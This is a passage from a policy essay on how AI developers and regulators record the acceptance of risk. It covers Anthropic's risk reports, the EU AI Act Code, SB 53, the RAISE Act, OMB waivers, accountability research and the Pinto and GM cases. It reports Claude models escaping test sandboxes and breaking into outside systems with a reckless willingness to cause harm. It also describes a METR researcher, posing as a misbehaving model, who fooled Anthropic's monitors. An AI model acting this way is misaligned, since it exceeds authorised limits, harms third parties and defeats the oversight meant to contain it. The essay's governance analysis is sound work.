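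That is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the exercises. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a role in these exercises would have been enough. That role would also have given the attacker a good excuse for asking dangerous questions. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378, up to about 10 per cent of the rest, or roughly 35 transcripts, could still contain a problem even though the 30 showed none.

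The gap already existed when Anthropic published its February ratings. The company now states that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has corrected the February rating for known weapons from very low to low. So whoever approved the report accepted a smaller risk than the real one. Under NASA's broad definition, the company had also accepted the larger risk without recognising it, but nobody had described that risk, compared it with a benefit or set a limit on it.

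Accepted and unnoticed risks need different remedies. A reviewer can check the reasons given at the time for accepting a risk, and the decision can have been sound even if it turned out badly. Nobody gave reasons for taking an unnoticed risk, so the remedy is to look for gaps and leave a margin for those that remain. Anthropic recognized part of this when it wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

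### Models outside their test environments

In 2026 several developers' models also got out of environments meant to contain them. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic first reported what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July. In each incident, a Claude model taking a hacking test reached the open internet through a configuration error and gained access to another organisation's systems.

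Nobody had accepted this risk, because everybody involved believed the tests were sealed off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. It had monitored tests, especially those run by outside partners, less closely than its staff's everyday use of AI agents. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, objects that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

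Developers may revise an incident record after a later assessment. Anthropic first described the events as closer to operational failures because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. It now thinks it took those statements too much at face value, and that the models showed biased reasoning and a reckless willingness to cause harm to finish a task. Its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

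Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. An early version of Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February risk report, had broken into a real system. A few weeks later, Anthropic rated the danger of Opus 4.6 acting harmfully on its own as very low. The rating may still have been defensible, because the threat it covers is far more serious than one break-in, but the people who approved it lacked evidence they would surely have wanted.

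### The reports against the eight questions

Anthropic's reports are the fullest public record of this kind, so it is fair to judge them by the same eight questions asked of the pump company. The verdicts below cover the February and August reports together and include April's update where it adds something.

| Question | Verdict | What Anthropic provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the hazard, and who is exposed? | Mostly answered | Detailed accounts of how harm could happen. The people exposed are the public at large, who have no representative |
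| 2. How large and how uncertain is the risk? | Partly | Words such as "low", with reasons and stated doubts but no figures or definitions |
| 3. Which requirement is unmet? | Partly | A comparison with the company's recommendations for the industry, which don't bind it |
| 4. What would delay cost, and whom? | Hardly | General benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier |
| 5. Which alternatives did it reject? | Hardly | No section in February that compares a release with a later or narrower one |
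| 6. Who signed, with what authority? | Partly | Named approving offices in the policy. The pilot also named its authors |
| 7. When does the permission end? | Partly | A new report every three to six months, and in April a list of observations that could change the assessment. No expiry date |
| 8. Who learns of it, and who reviews it? | Mostly answered | Publication, redacted passages that staff and some reviewers can read, and METR's reviews, which often come months later |

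Anthropic does best at describing dangers and worst at explaining its decision to accept them. Answers to questions 4 and 5, about what would have happened if the company had waited, would reveal the influence of competition. The February report details why Anthropic thinks sabotage is unlikely, but does not record whether anyone proposed delaying Opus 4.6 by a month to run a better survey.

### Other developers' records

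OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly record such judgments one model at a time. In its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI said it was treating the model as High risk in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI faced the same question as the missile team and answered it cautiously, treating missing evidence as a reason to raise the rating. In its announcements about Astra in August and September 2026, the company went further and recorded a decision to slow down and the reasons for it.

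Google DeepMind published a separate safety report with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, concluding that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels. This was a considerable improvement on the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was published late. But finding that a model is below a threshold is different from accepting the remaining risk, and readers learn little from the report about what risk the company would have tolerated.

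METR has also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in its Frontier Risk Report. METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have raised the alarm almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

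The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's disclosures about its own safeguards. Anthropic says it described the failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. A developer that never checks its contractors' traffic has nothing to report, but one that looks for gaps and publishes what it finds can expect a headline like The Next Web's.

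## What does the law require AI developers and agencies to write down?

Anthropic publishes its risk reports mainly because its own policy requires them, and it can change that policy. The European Union, California and New York have each passed laws that require some records from companies that build the most capable models. Only the European rules call for a company to explain in writing why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and the public has no right to read the explanation. None of the three limits how much risk a company may accept.

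### The European acceptance test

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while Meta refused to sign. Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign, and under the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

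The rules on accepting risk are in the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Its drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under these rules. Each signatory must take four steps:

1. It sets criteria in advance. For each of four dangers (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and mass manipulation), it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It describes the safeguards each tier calls for. It must approve this framework at least two weeks before a release.
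2. It compares the model with the criteria, allowing for the safety margin described earlier.
3. It decides. It may go on developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
4. It writes a justification for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The justification covers why the risk is acceptable, what margins the company used, which foreseeable conditions would make the argument fail, how the company reached its decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

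Suppose a developer decides that a model scoring 60 per cent on a laboratory troubleshooting test could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Better prompting after release raised earlier models' scores by up to 8 points, so the developer sets its limit at 52. The new model scores 49 and passes. The justification would fail if somebody found a technique that added 11 points, because the model would then reach 60. The developer can name that condition in its report and watch for it.

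If the condition comes about, the company must update its report within a reasonable time. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will be out within a month. This is more a review date than an expiry date, because the model stays on sale unless the company concludes that the risk has become unacceptable or the Commission steps in.

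Setting criteria first makes it harder to reword a claim to fit the results, as the pump company could have done after 40 hours. But each company writes its own criteria. The Code doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, and it allows estimates in words such as "moderate", the format Anthropic uses for its ratings. A company can also revise its criteria, as long as it records how and why.

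The justification need not cover what would be lost by delaying or which alternatives the company rejected, the two points covered worst in Anthropic's reports. The Code is strict in one way, since it doesn't list a rival's release date among the reasons for accepting a risk. But a company in a hurry could interpret its own criteria more generously, and the AI Office might see no sign that urgency had affected the decision.

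The Code makes one explicit allowance for what others have released. A company need not meet the Code's security requirements for a model if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is an argument from marginal risk, but a fairly sound one, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model.

The Code also suggests a division of responsibility like NASA's. Heads of research or product own the risks their work creates, and an executive who runs neither monitors those risks. But the Code doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto.

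### What the Commission sees and what the public sees

| Record | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework with the acceptance criteria | Full text, within five business days of approval | A summary, where necessary |
| Reasons for going ahead | In full, by release | No specific duty |
| Test results, with at least five random samples from each relevant test | In full, by release or up to 15 business days later | A high-level description, where necessary |
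| Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty |
| Other key decisions about risk | On request | No duty |

A company that the AI Office believes is acting in good faith may send its full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still supply without delay its reasons for going ahead. NASA's real-time waiver has a similar order of priorities.

The requirement in the last row of the table is weak because a company must keep track of its key decisions but can wait to compile them until the AI Office asks. After an accident, its staff would compile the record already knowing what it ought to show.

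"Where necessary" means that a company has to publish a summary only if this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company can remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards. There is a good argument for some secrecy, because a full report could show people how to get round the filters. The argument is weaker for the reasons behind a decision, because explaining why the company considered waiting a month but didn't would rarely help anyone build a weapon.

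### How OpenAI applies the test

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the framework the company maintains under the Code, and also serves as its framework under California law. It covers dangers that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

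If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" that reduce it enough. If the risk is within those levels, allowing for safety margins, OpenAI may approve the release. It then documents its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might fail. So far, this process follows the Code closely.

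But the document never defines an acceptable level of risk. It describes three tiers of capability for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For example, a Tier 2 model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, and a Tier 3 model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Reaching a tier doesn't bar a model's release, and the document doesn't match particular safeguards to particular tiers. Whether a model has reached a tier is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

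The document has no table of tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The Code requires tiers for manipulation, so the unpublished framework presumably includes them.

OpenAI could fairly reply that somebody has to exercise judgment, because tests of dangerous capabilities are imprecise. It treats a single round of testing as showing the least a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out. These practices rightly put the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, but an outsider still can't learn from them which risk OpenAI would refuse.

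Only the Preparedness Framework contains the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards when a rival is careless. If OpenAI used that clause, it would presumably still have to find the residual risk acceptable under the legal document. That document does not define "acceptable", which weakens the requirement.

### Enforcement and the first inquiries

The duties on the most capable models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing a request for information,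 according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But the Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The first test of these powers is an inquiry into the models that escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the inquiry on 14 October. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

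On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, then, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic.

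The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies at all, since it exempts research and the models escaped during testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the research exemption applies, a company could run its most dangerous experiments without the written assessment it needs for release. The Code covers development as well as release, but a voluntary code presumably can't extend the Act. By contrast, MIL-STD-882E also covers tests.

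An American inquiry has less legal force because it comes from a single member of Congress, who cannot compel answers. Greg Casar, who had questioned Anthropic about the incidents, complained on 2 September that the company had withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of his questions. He still wanted to know how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment, and when staff must tell the company's leaders, the people affected and the government about an incident. Anthropic had agreed to an independent review by METR, but Casar could do little about the unanswered questions except set a new deadline of 15 September.

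### California makes promises binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These developers must publish a framework that describes how they set danger thresholds, apply safeguards and review both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. With each new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside testers. A system card can serve as this report. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable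 schedule they choose.

The public cannot see those internal-use summaries. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed such assessments from the public disclosure requirements while amending the bill. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for that penalty.

SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks but doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. A company that promised never to release a certain kind of model could therefore face a penalty if it did. A company with a vague framework is much less likely to be penalized, which gives every company a reason to promise little. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework, which refers to an "acceptable" level of risk without defining it, as the document the law applies to. The law may therefore not require OpenAI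 to follow the stricter conditions in its Preparedness Framework.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements outside the framework. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's February rating for known weapons was too low because nobody knew that some filters were off, so it would probably be exempt.

It is harder to say who would discover a false statement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no means of verifying what companies report. The law relies partly on their staff. Developers may not retaliate against employees working on critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous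 internal channel and give whoever used it monthly updates. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Contractors lost this protection against retaliation when the bill was amended.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The break-ins of 2026 might not qualify, because most categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Under the European Code, a signatory must report a serious cyberattack involving its model within five days, even if no one is hurt.

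SB 53 also limits one kind of argument from marginal risk. A developer may disregard the danger from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source such as a textbook, but not if the only such source is a general-purpose AI model, such as a rival's chatbot.

### New York removed its limit

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came closer to setting a limit. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed those amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments deleted the prohibition and a duty to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

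Neither state therefore sets a level of risk that a developer may not accept. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul had complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". Nobody could have told a developer in advance where "unreasonable" began, but courts apply the same word in ordinary negligence cases, and British employers have an equally open-ended duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. The prohibition would at least have given a developer a reason to write down why its risk was reasonable.

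| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report a safety incident within | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Mandatory outside audit | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, possibly $3 million for repeat violations |
| Level of risk that nobody may accept | None | None |

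The dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, and the entries on incidents and whistleblowers come from MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) gives the higher penalty for repeat violations, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a flat penalty cap of $1 million. New York's law could become stricter than California's, because its financial regulator has broad power to add rules. Federal action could weaken both laws. A week before Hochul signed, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws.

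### Waivers at civilian agencies

Federal agencies must also keep records when they use AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the rules for civilian agencies in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, keep it under human oversight and give those affected a way to appeal. If the system falls short of these minimum practices, the agency must stop using it or obtain a waiver.

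Unlike the Department of War's Barrier Removal Board, a civilian agency needs specific written grounds to waive a practice. The agency's chief AI officer decides in coordination with other relevant officials. The officer must first assess the risk of the particular system in its setting, then determine in writing that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations.

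An agency might want to use AI to rank calls for rescue during a flood, when proper testing would take two weeks. Under the first ground, the officer would compare the danger of an untested system with the danger of slower rescues, much as NASA does for a real-time waiver. The second ground is looser because the officer has to show only that testing would get in the way of important work, not that skipping the test would leave people safer.

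The chief AI officer must keep a central list of waivers, report them to OMB and reassess them if the conditions of use change significantly. The officer can revoke a waiver at any time. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, so the public should learn more about an agency's waivers than about a developer's reasons under the European Code.

The memo has two weaknesses. It makes the chief AI officer responsible for promoting the use of AI as well as for granting waivers, so the officer has an interest in granting waivers. It also exempts small, time-limited pilot projects from needing a waiver if the officer has certified them. A label like "pilot" can make an exception unnecessary, as "experimental" did for Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

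It is unclear how many waivers agencies have granted. Each agency publishes its own. Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean either that agencies follow the minimum practices or that they have classified their riskier systems as pilots or as not high-impact.

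## Does writing a risk down change the decision?

The European Code, the waiver rules for American agencies and some developers' own policies all require somebody to write down why a risk is worth taking. This record would help an investigator even if it never changed a decision. Supporters of these duties also hope that people who must explain a risk will take fewer bad ones. Challenger's waivers and the Nimrod's safety case show that a signed document can't guarantee this. Psychologists have tested narrower versions of the idea, often on students with little at stake.

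### Explaining yourself to a stranger

In this research, accountability means expecting to justify one's judgments to someone else. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments and found that accountability improves judgment only under fairly narrow conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming a view, that they will have to explain how they reached it to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know.

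A 1983 experiment by Philip Tetlock illustrates the importance of timing. Students read evidence about a murder case, with either the incriminating or the exonerating evidence first. Those who never had to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first, while those who knew from the start that they would have to justify it did not. Telling students they would have to justify their verdict only after they had read the evidence made little difference.

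People who don't know what their audience thinks try to anticipate its objections, a useful response that Tetlock calls "preemptive self-criticism". If they do know, the easy course is to agree with it. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. Suppose the infusion pump company's project manager promises delivery on Friday and then fills in a risk form for a boss who wants to ship. The manager will probably use the form to defend shipping. The form would be more likely to change the decision if the manager had to write it before anyone set the date, for a safety board that had not taken a position.

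Later reviewers disagree about how often accountability helps. In *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) reviewed 266 experiments and found many desirable effects, but warned that the results don't always carry over to government. Tetlock told Government Executive (Beck, 2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Both could be right, because researchers can deliberately create the conditions under which accountability helps, which offices rarely do.

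Two experiments with professionals found different effects of accountability. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, describes one in which regulators and students judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability appeared to improve the regulators' work. It affected how long they took, and they recalled the information more accurately and did not overweight what they had seen last. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize information that would please the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. A release decision at an AI company is probably closer to the advertising meeting, because everyone in the room knows the company wants to sell the model.

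It also matters what people have to answer for. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter on intelligence analysis, lists studies in which accountability made people more defensive or more reluctant to abandon a failing investment. In one, from 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw asked students how much more to spend on marketing a product that was doing badly. Students who expected others to judge their results spent more than those who expected others to judge how they had decided.

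That favours records of reasoning, but a longer experiment had mixed results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) reports a ten-month tournament in which researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy forecast better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, answering for reasoning made people better at sharing what they knew.

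A company that puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 may never find out whether it was right, whereas forecasters in a tournament soon do. Someone reviewing the company's estimate therefore has little to judge except the reasoning. Tetlock and Mellers warn that this kind of review can become a ritual that mainly serves to deflect outside critics.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

In an acceptance record, someone who gains from going ahead discloses that a danger remains. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, but an earlier experiment suggests that disclosure can backfire.

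In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), about 150 students played a game with jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jar more closely and sent the estimators a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the estimator guessed high. The researchers told some of the estimators paired with the second kind of adviser about this conflict of interest.

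| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| High guesses, estimator not told | $20 | $17 |
| High guesses, estimator told | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by about $4. Estimators discounted the advice more, but by less than $3, so their guesses still rose. According to Cain and colleagues, advisers exaggerate more both because they expect people to discount the advice and because they feel morally free to do so once the other side has had fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both explanations and found that people discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. This supports putting an outside opinion next to the company's own in an acceptance record.

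Later results are mixed. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt reported in 2010 that the harm from disclosure depended on whether participants had experience with the game and whether advisers had a reputation to protect. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and norms reduced the harm in some experiments. But they argue that disclosure works best in lab experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has an interest in defending the original finding, but the objection is fair for AI, where overconfidence is a more likely problem than lying.

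Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein reported a more hopeful result in 2014. When advisers could turn down a conflict of interest in advance, more of them did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A developer might similarly stop tying an executive's bonus to a launch date if the acceptance record had to mention the bonus.

### What the Pinto memo was

Companies also have a legal reason to avoid candid records. The usual example is the Ford Pinto, a cheap small car of the 1970s with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. In 1972 another car hit a Pinto from behind, and the fire killed the driver and severely injured a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A jury later awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the courts reduced to $3.5 million. In the popular version, Ford had calculated in a memo that compensating burned customers would cost less than an $11 repair.

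The memo was real, but it was about something else. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, explains that Ford wrote it in response to a possible federal safety rule, and that it concerned fires after rollovers instead of rear-end crashes. WardsAuto, a trade publication summarising research by the law professor Gary Schwartz, adds that it covered American vehicles in general and did not discuss what Ford might owe in court. The calculation was as follows:

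- Benefit: 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700, or about $49.5 million.
- Cost: 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each, or $137.5 million.

The weak point in Ford's analysis is the $200,000 it assigned to each death. Viscusi traces this figure to typical court awards, which mostly replace the dead person's lost income, while WardsAuto says that Ford put a value on life because the regulators did. With the other figures unchanged, any value above about $690,000 per death would have justified the cost of the safety measure. Viscusi would use the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from the extra pay workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. That value is roughly ten times a worker's lifetime earnings, so Ford's method probably gave the wrong answer.

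The memo is therefore poor evidence that Ford decided to let Pinto owners burn. It is a good example of how a written record lets outsiders find a mistake, which is much harder when a company makes the same judgment without writing it down.

### Why a lawyer might advise silence

In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), Viscusi tested whether jurors punish a company for doing this kind of analysis. The 489 participants, all eligible for jury service, read about a carmaker that had declined to spend $40 million on a better electrical system that would have prevented ten expected deaths. A court had already awarded compensation to the victims' families. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had decided. In a follow-up with 206 people, Viscusi (2002) tested two more versions.

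| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000, the amount of the court's award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, as the safety regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company ignored (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
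| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had made cars safer (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

Analysing the risk barely changed how many people wanted to punish the company, but it raised the penalty they chose. The company that followed the government's own method faced the largest penalty. By that method it was right to decline, since ten lives at $3 million each come to less than $40 million. Viscusi suspects that people took the company's figure as a starting point and felt that the penalty had to exceed it. In the last row, a good explanation brought the award back down to $1 million, which is more encouraging for anyone who keeps records.

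These were individuals reading a short story, whereas a real jury hears both sides at length and then deliberates. Vidmar made this criticism of a wider set of mock-juror studies by Viscusi and others in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (2004). Exxon, which was fighting a punitive award of about $5 billion, had paid for much of that research, though not necessarily for this study. Vidmar also quotes Robert MacCoun, who considered Viscusi's data "too modest" to justify taking punitive damages away from juries. Real punitive awards are also rare. Vidmar and Mary Rose counted about 23 a year in Florida's state courts between 1989 and 1998, of which fewer than two a year (about 7 per cent) involved dangerous products.

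A company's lawyer will still worry about the rare enormous award. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM) after a fuel fire burned six people, though the judge later cut this to about $1.1 billion. A GM engineer, Edward Ivey, had calculated in 1973 that preventing such fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. The victims' lawyers put the cost of moving the fuel tank at $8.59. Jurors told reporters that the company had valued life too lightly.

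Punitive damages often depend on whether a company knew of a danger and went ahead anyway, and a written record of accepting the risk comes close to proving that it knew. Jurors also see that record after the accident, when the victim is in the courtroom and the rejected safeguard looks cheap. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell staff to raise safety concerns by telephone to avoid creating a written record.

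GM told its staff to keep certain words out of their reports, including "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "Titanic" and "you're toast". GM officials classed a faulty ignition switch as a "convenience" issue, although it could cut a car's power and disable its airbags. The company attributed 13 deaths to the switch, and the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims by January 2015. Viscusi thinks GM learned from earlier verdicts to avoid frank analysis, but admits that nobody has established the link.

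Not writing a risk down isn't clearly the safer legal strategy either. In Viscusi's experiment, 85 per cent of people wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis. And a company that never writes down a danger is more likely to leave it unfixed, which leads to more accidents and lawsuits.

### Making candour less costly

American law keeps confidential requests for legal advice out of court, so a company could commission its risk analysis through its lawyers. Congress went further for health care in 2005 by protecting certain safety reports that hospitals send to outside specialists. The objection to legal privilege is that it deprives injured people of evidence, and a company could send ordinary engineering decisions through the legal department to hide them. The company also can't easily share a privileged record with customers, such as the hospitals that need to know about the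 pump's unfinished test.

Aviation offers a different precedent, in which pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes to NASA since 1976. NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally won't penalise someone for an accidental violation they reported within ten days. But the protection excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations, and accepting a risk is always deliberate. A record of that acceptance also needs a name on it. The precedent therefore works better for an employee who discovers that a safety filter has been off for months than for the executive who approves a release.

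Viscusi proposes protecting good-faith safety analysis more directly. If a company followed the government's method and the analysis showed that a safety measure cost more than it was worth, only the company could introduce the analysis in court. A company that rejected a measure worth its cost would get no protection.

This would reward careful work, but the company also supplies the estimate of the danger. The electrical system costs $40 million, and the Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $9.1 million in 2015. If the company expects the system to prevent ten deaths, the benefit is $91 million and it should make the change. If it expects four, the benefit is $36.4 million, so it can decline and keep the analysis from the victims' lawyers. Viscusi suggests that the department could review such analyses. That would help with cars, but regulators have far less data for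 checking an estimate of how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe.

A company could instead deposit a sealed, dated record with a neutral body, which would open it only after a serious accident. Cockpit voice recordings work somewhat like this, since investigators can listen to them after a crash but US law restricts their release and their use in lawsuits. Sealing the record would stop anyone from rewriting the reasons with hindsight. It might also improve the decision, because the company wouldn't know who would eventually read the record or what views they would hold. But nobody outside the company would check the reasoning while there was still time to change the decision, and the record would stay sealed if nobody traced the harm to the product.

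Penalties for having no record would make it expensive for a company to leave a risk unwritten, if they were large enough. GM was fined $35 million, the legal maximum, for failing to report the ignition defect, but in 2007 it had estimated that a recall would cost $100 million. The main objection is that a company can satisfy such a rule with a bland form, and GM's list of forbidden words shows how bland a form can get. A regulator would have to read some of the records and reject the empty ones.

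Penalties and protection would probably work better together than separately. Without protection, a company has reason to write as little as possible, and it can write nothing at all if there is no penalty for that. The protection should cover only the analysis, so that victims can still sue over the decision itself. Otherwise a company could gain immunity by describing a danger well and doing nothing about it.

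### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests an acceptance record. Most participants in the accountability experiments had little to gain from one answer over another. The advisers in the coin game did profit from bad advice, but somebody else made the final guess and nobody could get hurt. Viscusi's mock jurors judged a company after the event, so their answers can't be used to tell whether its analysis had led to a better decision. The experiments don't show whether a record reduces harm when the person who signs it profits from going ahead and other people bear the risk.

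It would be very hard to tell whether writing a risk down changes decisions by counting accidents. If each release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident and keeping records halved that chance, researchers would need about 47,000 releases with records and as many without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They could instead study the decisions themselves, for instance by paying software teams a real bonus for shipping on time, planting a fault that testing only partly reveals, and having a random half of the teams complete an acceptance record before deciding. They could then count how many teams in each group delayed the release or added a safeguard.

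## What would a risk acceptance record for an AI release contain?

An AI developer could copy most of the forms that NASA and the Pentagon use, but a signature on them would carry less weight. A commander who accepts a risk acts under public authority. The FDA doesn't sell the drugs it authorises, and it can issue an EUA only after a cabinet member has declared an emergency. After the Columbia accident, shuttle crews had to consent to the risk. By contrast, an AI developer decides for itself whether a release is urgent, and it profits if the answer is yes. Most of the people it might harm are outsiders who can't refuse the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent checks on developers, says that outsiders have "little ability to scrutinize or contest" the results.

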